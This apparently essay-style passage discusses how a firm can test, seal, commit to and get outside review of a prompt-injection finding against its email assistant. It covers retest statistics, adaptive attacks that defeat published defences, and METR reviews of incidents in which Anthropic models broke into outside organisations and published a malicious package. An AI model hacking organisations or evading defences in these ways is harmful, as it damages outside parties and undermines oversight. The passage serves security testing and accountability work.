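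The firm's developers will want to rerun old attacks whenever they change the product. These regression tests should run only against the staging copy. The test program can fetch the attack from the sealed store, insert it into the invented mailbox and report "A-040 passed" or "A-040 failed" without printing the text. Otherwise the attack ends up in the build logs, which the whole company can often read. A larger problem is that developers may block the recorded example without fixing the underlying flaw. A filter that recognises those 84 words will always pass the test, but it won't stop an attacker who rewords the email.

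Hidden test sets address that weakness. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released AILuminate in December 2024 to measure how often language models respond unsafely to hazardous requests. It prepared about 12,000 practice prompts for developers and kept about 12,000 more hidden for official scoring. A developer who trains a model to refuse only the practice prompts should gain little on the official test.

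Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for mistakes, and anyone who tests a rented model has to send the prompts through its owner's computers. After enough official tests, a developer could in principle collect much of the hidden set. MLCommons can replace prompts and make developers promise not to keep them, but it can't easily verify the promise.

The email firm can do the same on a small scale. If several wordings of an attack succeed, it can give half to the developers and save the rest for the retest. If the repair stops only the wordings the developers saw, it is filtering particular sentences and the underlying weakness remains.

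### Training-exclusion strings

A test file that reaches the public internet may end up in a later model's training data. The model could then do well on the test because it was trained on the answers, or learn behaviour from test transcripts. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had absorbed details of a fictional scenario from published transcripts of one of the company's experiments.

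BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models that over 400 researchers released in 2022, popularised a way to keep test data out of training material. Its files carry a long unique identifier, called a training-exclusion string, and a notice that the data should never be used for training. A developer can search for the string and drop every document that contains it. The planted markers in the firm's invented records are also unique strings, but they are there to reveal a leak rather than to request that outside developers exclude the data.

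Developers can ignore the request. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had inadvertently mixed parts of BIG-bench into the training data and left the benchmark out of its results. Users later got other models to recite the BIG-bench string, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and, by one account, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 2025.

A model that recites the string must have seen it in training, but may not have seen the tasks, because many web pages quote the string while discussing it. A model that can't recite the string may still have trained on copies of the tasks that lacked it. Developers could settle the matter by letting an outsider audit their filters, but no such audit seems to be public. The record therefore contains at least one admitted failure and several suspicious cases, but no estimate of how often filtering works.

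The firm should put an identifying string in any test file it shares, since adding one takes almost no effort. The string should go in the file's header, outside the text that the assistant reads, because a model that recognises it will detect the test. The string also makes leaked files easier to find, both for researchers and for anyone collecting attacks. Adding it does not justify publishing something the firm would otherwise withhold.

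### Proving later what the firm held

When the firm publishes its summary, a sceptic may suspect that no email existed, or that the firm will write a more impressive one afterwards. A hash commitment partly addresses this by letting the firm lock in the text now and reveal it later.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. For example, the fingerprint of "abc" starts with ba7816bf and ends with f20015ad.

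That example also shows the problem with fingerprinting the email directly. Anyone who suspects that the secret is "abc" can compute the fingerprint and confirm it. If an attacker had worked out most of the planted email from the public summary and had a million possible phrasings left, they could check them all on a laptop in about a second.

The firm therefore adds a long random value. Let m be the exact text of the email, r a string of 256 random bits and H the hash function. On 13 January the firm publishes

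c = H(r followed by m)

and keeps r and m in the sealed store. To open the commitment later, it publishes both, and anybody can put them together, compute the fingerprint and compare it with c.

An attacker who wants to test a guess at m now has to guess r as well, and r has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all for one phrasing would take around 4 × 10⁵⁷ years. The firm has to generate r with a proper random-number generator, because a date or a colleague's name would be as easy to guess as the email.

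Small mistakes can spoil the scheme. The firm must fix the length of r in advance, because otherwise it could count the email's opening line as part of r and reveal an email without it. One added space changes the fingerprint, so the firm must keep the file unedited. It should also publish c somewhere it can't alter the date, such as a timestamping service, since a date on its own website proves little.

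If the commitment opens correctly, it proves that somebody had the text by 13 January, but not that the email works. The firm could have committed to an attack that failed every time. Including the transcript adds little evidence, because somebody could have made it up. The commitment also doesn't prove who wrote the email, since anyone who received a copy could publish their own fingerprint of it.

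A dishonest firm could publish fifty fingerprints and later reveal only the finding behind the one that suits it. Readers should therefore expect a numbered list, with a line on what each fingerprint covers. Anthropic's public list of software flaws comes close, with a dated fingerprint for each flaw.

Each file should have its own r, so that the firm can reveal one email without exposing the rest. If the head of security destroys the email or its r at the April review, the firm should note beside the fingerprint that it can no longer be checked.

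### What a clean retest shows

The retest of item A-040 produced no leaks in 300 attempts. "The assistant is now safe" would be a much larger claim than that. A better statement gives the version, dates, configuration and number of attempts, then the parts nobody tested:

> Between 25 and 27 January 2027, item A-040 caused no leak in 300 attempts on the corrected staging copy, using the model version and settings listed in the appendix. The result does not apply to other wordings, to later versions of the model or to attacks spread over several conversations.

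The number of attempts gives an upper limit on how often the email could still work. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The bound after 300 clean attempts is just under 1%. For small p, the bound after n clean attempts is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This gives 1% for 300 attempts. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 attempts, or 150 hours at 20 an hour.

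All 300 attempts used the same email, so the bound applies only to that email. If the testers had instead tried ten wordings 30 times each and every attempt had failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar wordings that work would be about 26%, because n would be the ten wordings rather than the 300 attempts. Readers could not tell these two cases apart if the report gave only the total of 300.

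The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts. It describes the average result of repeating the testers' procedure, which an attacker has no reason to do. If one wording in 10,000 works every time and the others never do, a tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 97% chance of finding nothing and would report a bound of 1%. That bound is correct for wordings chosen at random, but an attacker who adjusts each email in response to the last reply until one works can then reuse that wording and succeed every time.

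In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each defence. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The 60 new wordings in the firm's retest were a modest attempt to imitate such an attacker. The tester chose each one after reading the assistant's last answer, so the attempts weren't independent, and an upper bound of 3/60 on the leak rate would be meaningless. It is more honest to report that one tester with full knowledge of the repair tried for three hours and found no leak. Readers can then judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

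For this finding, the 3,540 requests to the lookup tool are better evidence than all 360 emails, because they cover every pair of customers and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive an email is. But they test only the lookup tool, and the assistant could also leak an address from old messages in the mailbox without using it. The report should list that route among the things the retest did not settle.

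All of these statements go out of date. The essay cites an OpenAI paper that treats red-team findings as evidence about one point in time. If the provider replaces the model in March, the firm should mark the January result as outdated until it reruns the test.

### Can anyone check a sealed finding?

Readers of the public summary have to trust the firm, because withholding the attack makes it hard to tell whether the firm exaggerated the flaw to look diligent or called a serious one minor. OWASP's manual, published on 20 October 2026, emphasises reproducible findings, but the public can't reproduce this one.

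The usual answer is that an outside reviewer can verify the finding. The firm could ask someone with no stake in the product to open item A-040, check it against the published fingerprint and run it on a staging copy restored to its state before the repair. The reviewer should choose which other transcripts to read, since the firm might pick flattering ones. This would take a day or two, and the reviewer could then confirm the finding publicly without publishing the email.

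Anthropic tried this on a much larger scale after its models broke into outside organisations. On 30 July 2026 it said it was in talks with METR about an independent review, with access to all the transcripts and the models involved. It also promised to release within a week one lightly redacted transcript of the run in which a model published the malicious package. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and said it would work to release them when it could.

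Both plans took longer than that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, still described the METR review as planned. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement allowing its employees to share confidential information with METR. The same announcement presented the transcript as a new release, so Anthropic seems to have missed its deadline by about a month. The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to Hakan.

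Preparing files for an outside reviewer can prompt an organisation to re-examine its own records. Anthropic came across the transcripts of the fourth incident while gathering files for METR, before the review began.

METR still does not appear to have published its findings. Its list of updates, whose latest entry is from 5 November, has no report on these incidents, though it also omits METR's August report on OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has said METR can take as long as it needs.

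The terms varied across METR's other completed reviews for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could compare them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its February 2026 report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to point out every conclusion that rested on evidence the public could not see. The email firm's reviewer should do the same so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

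The terms were less favourable in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. They disclosed this at the start, and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. The disclosure is reassuring about this review, but a veto weakens the whole series because readers would probably never learn about a review that Anthropic had stopped.

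In November METR published a heavily redacted study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that removing them "makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

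An outside review therefore only partly answers the objection. The public still has to trust someone, and how much the review helps depends on what the reviewer could examine and who could stop publication. The reviewer's funding matters too. METR takes no payment from AI companies, Scripps News reports, but it does accept free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own report on OpenAI's agents was 91 pages long but relied on partial access, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

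The email firm can offer its reviewer better terms than these, because it has much less to keep secret. It can agree in writing that it may cut only the attack text and any passwords from the review, and that it has no veto. The reviewer should state who paid for the work, list what the firm did not let them open, and say how many cuts were made.
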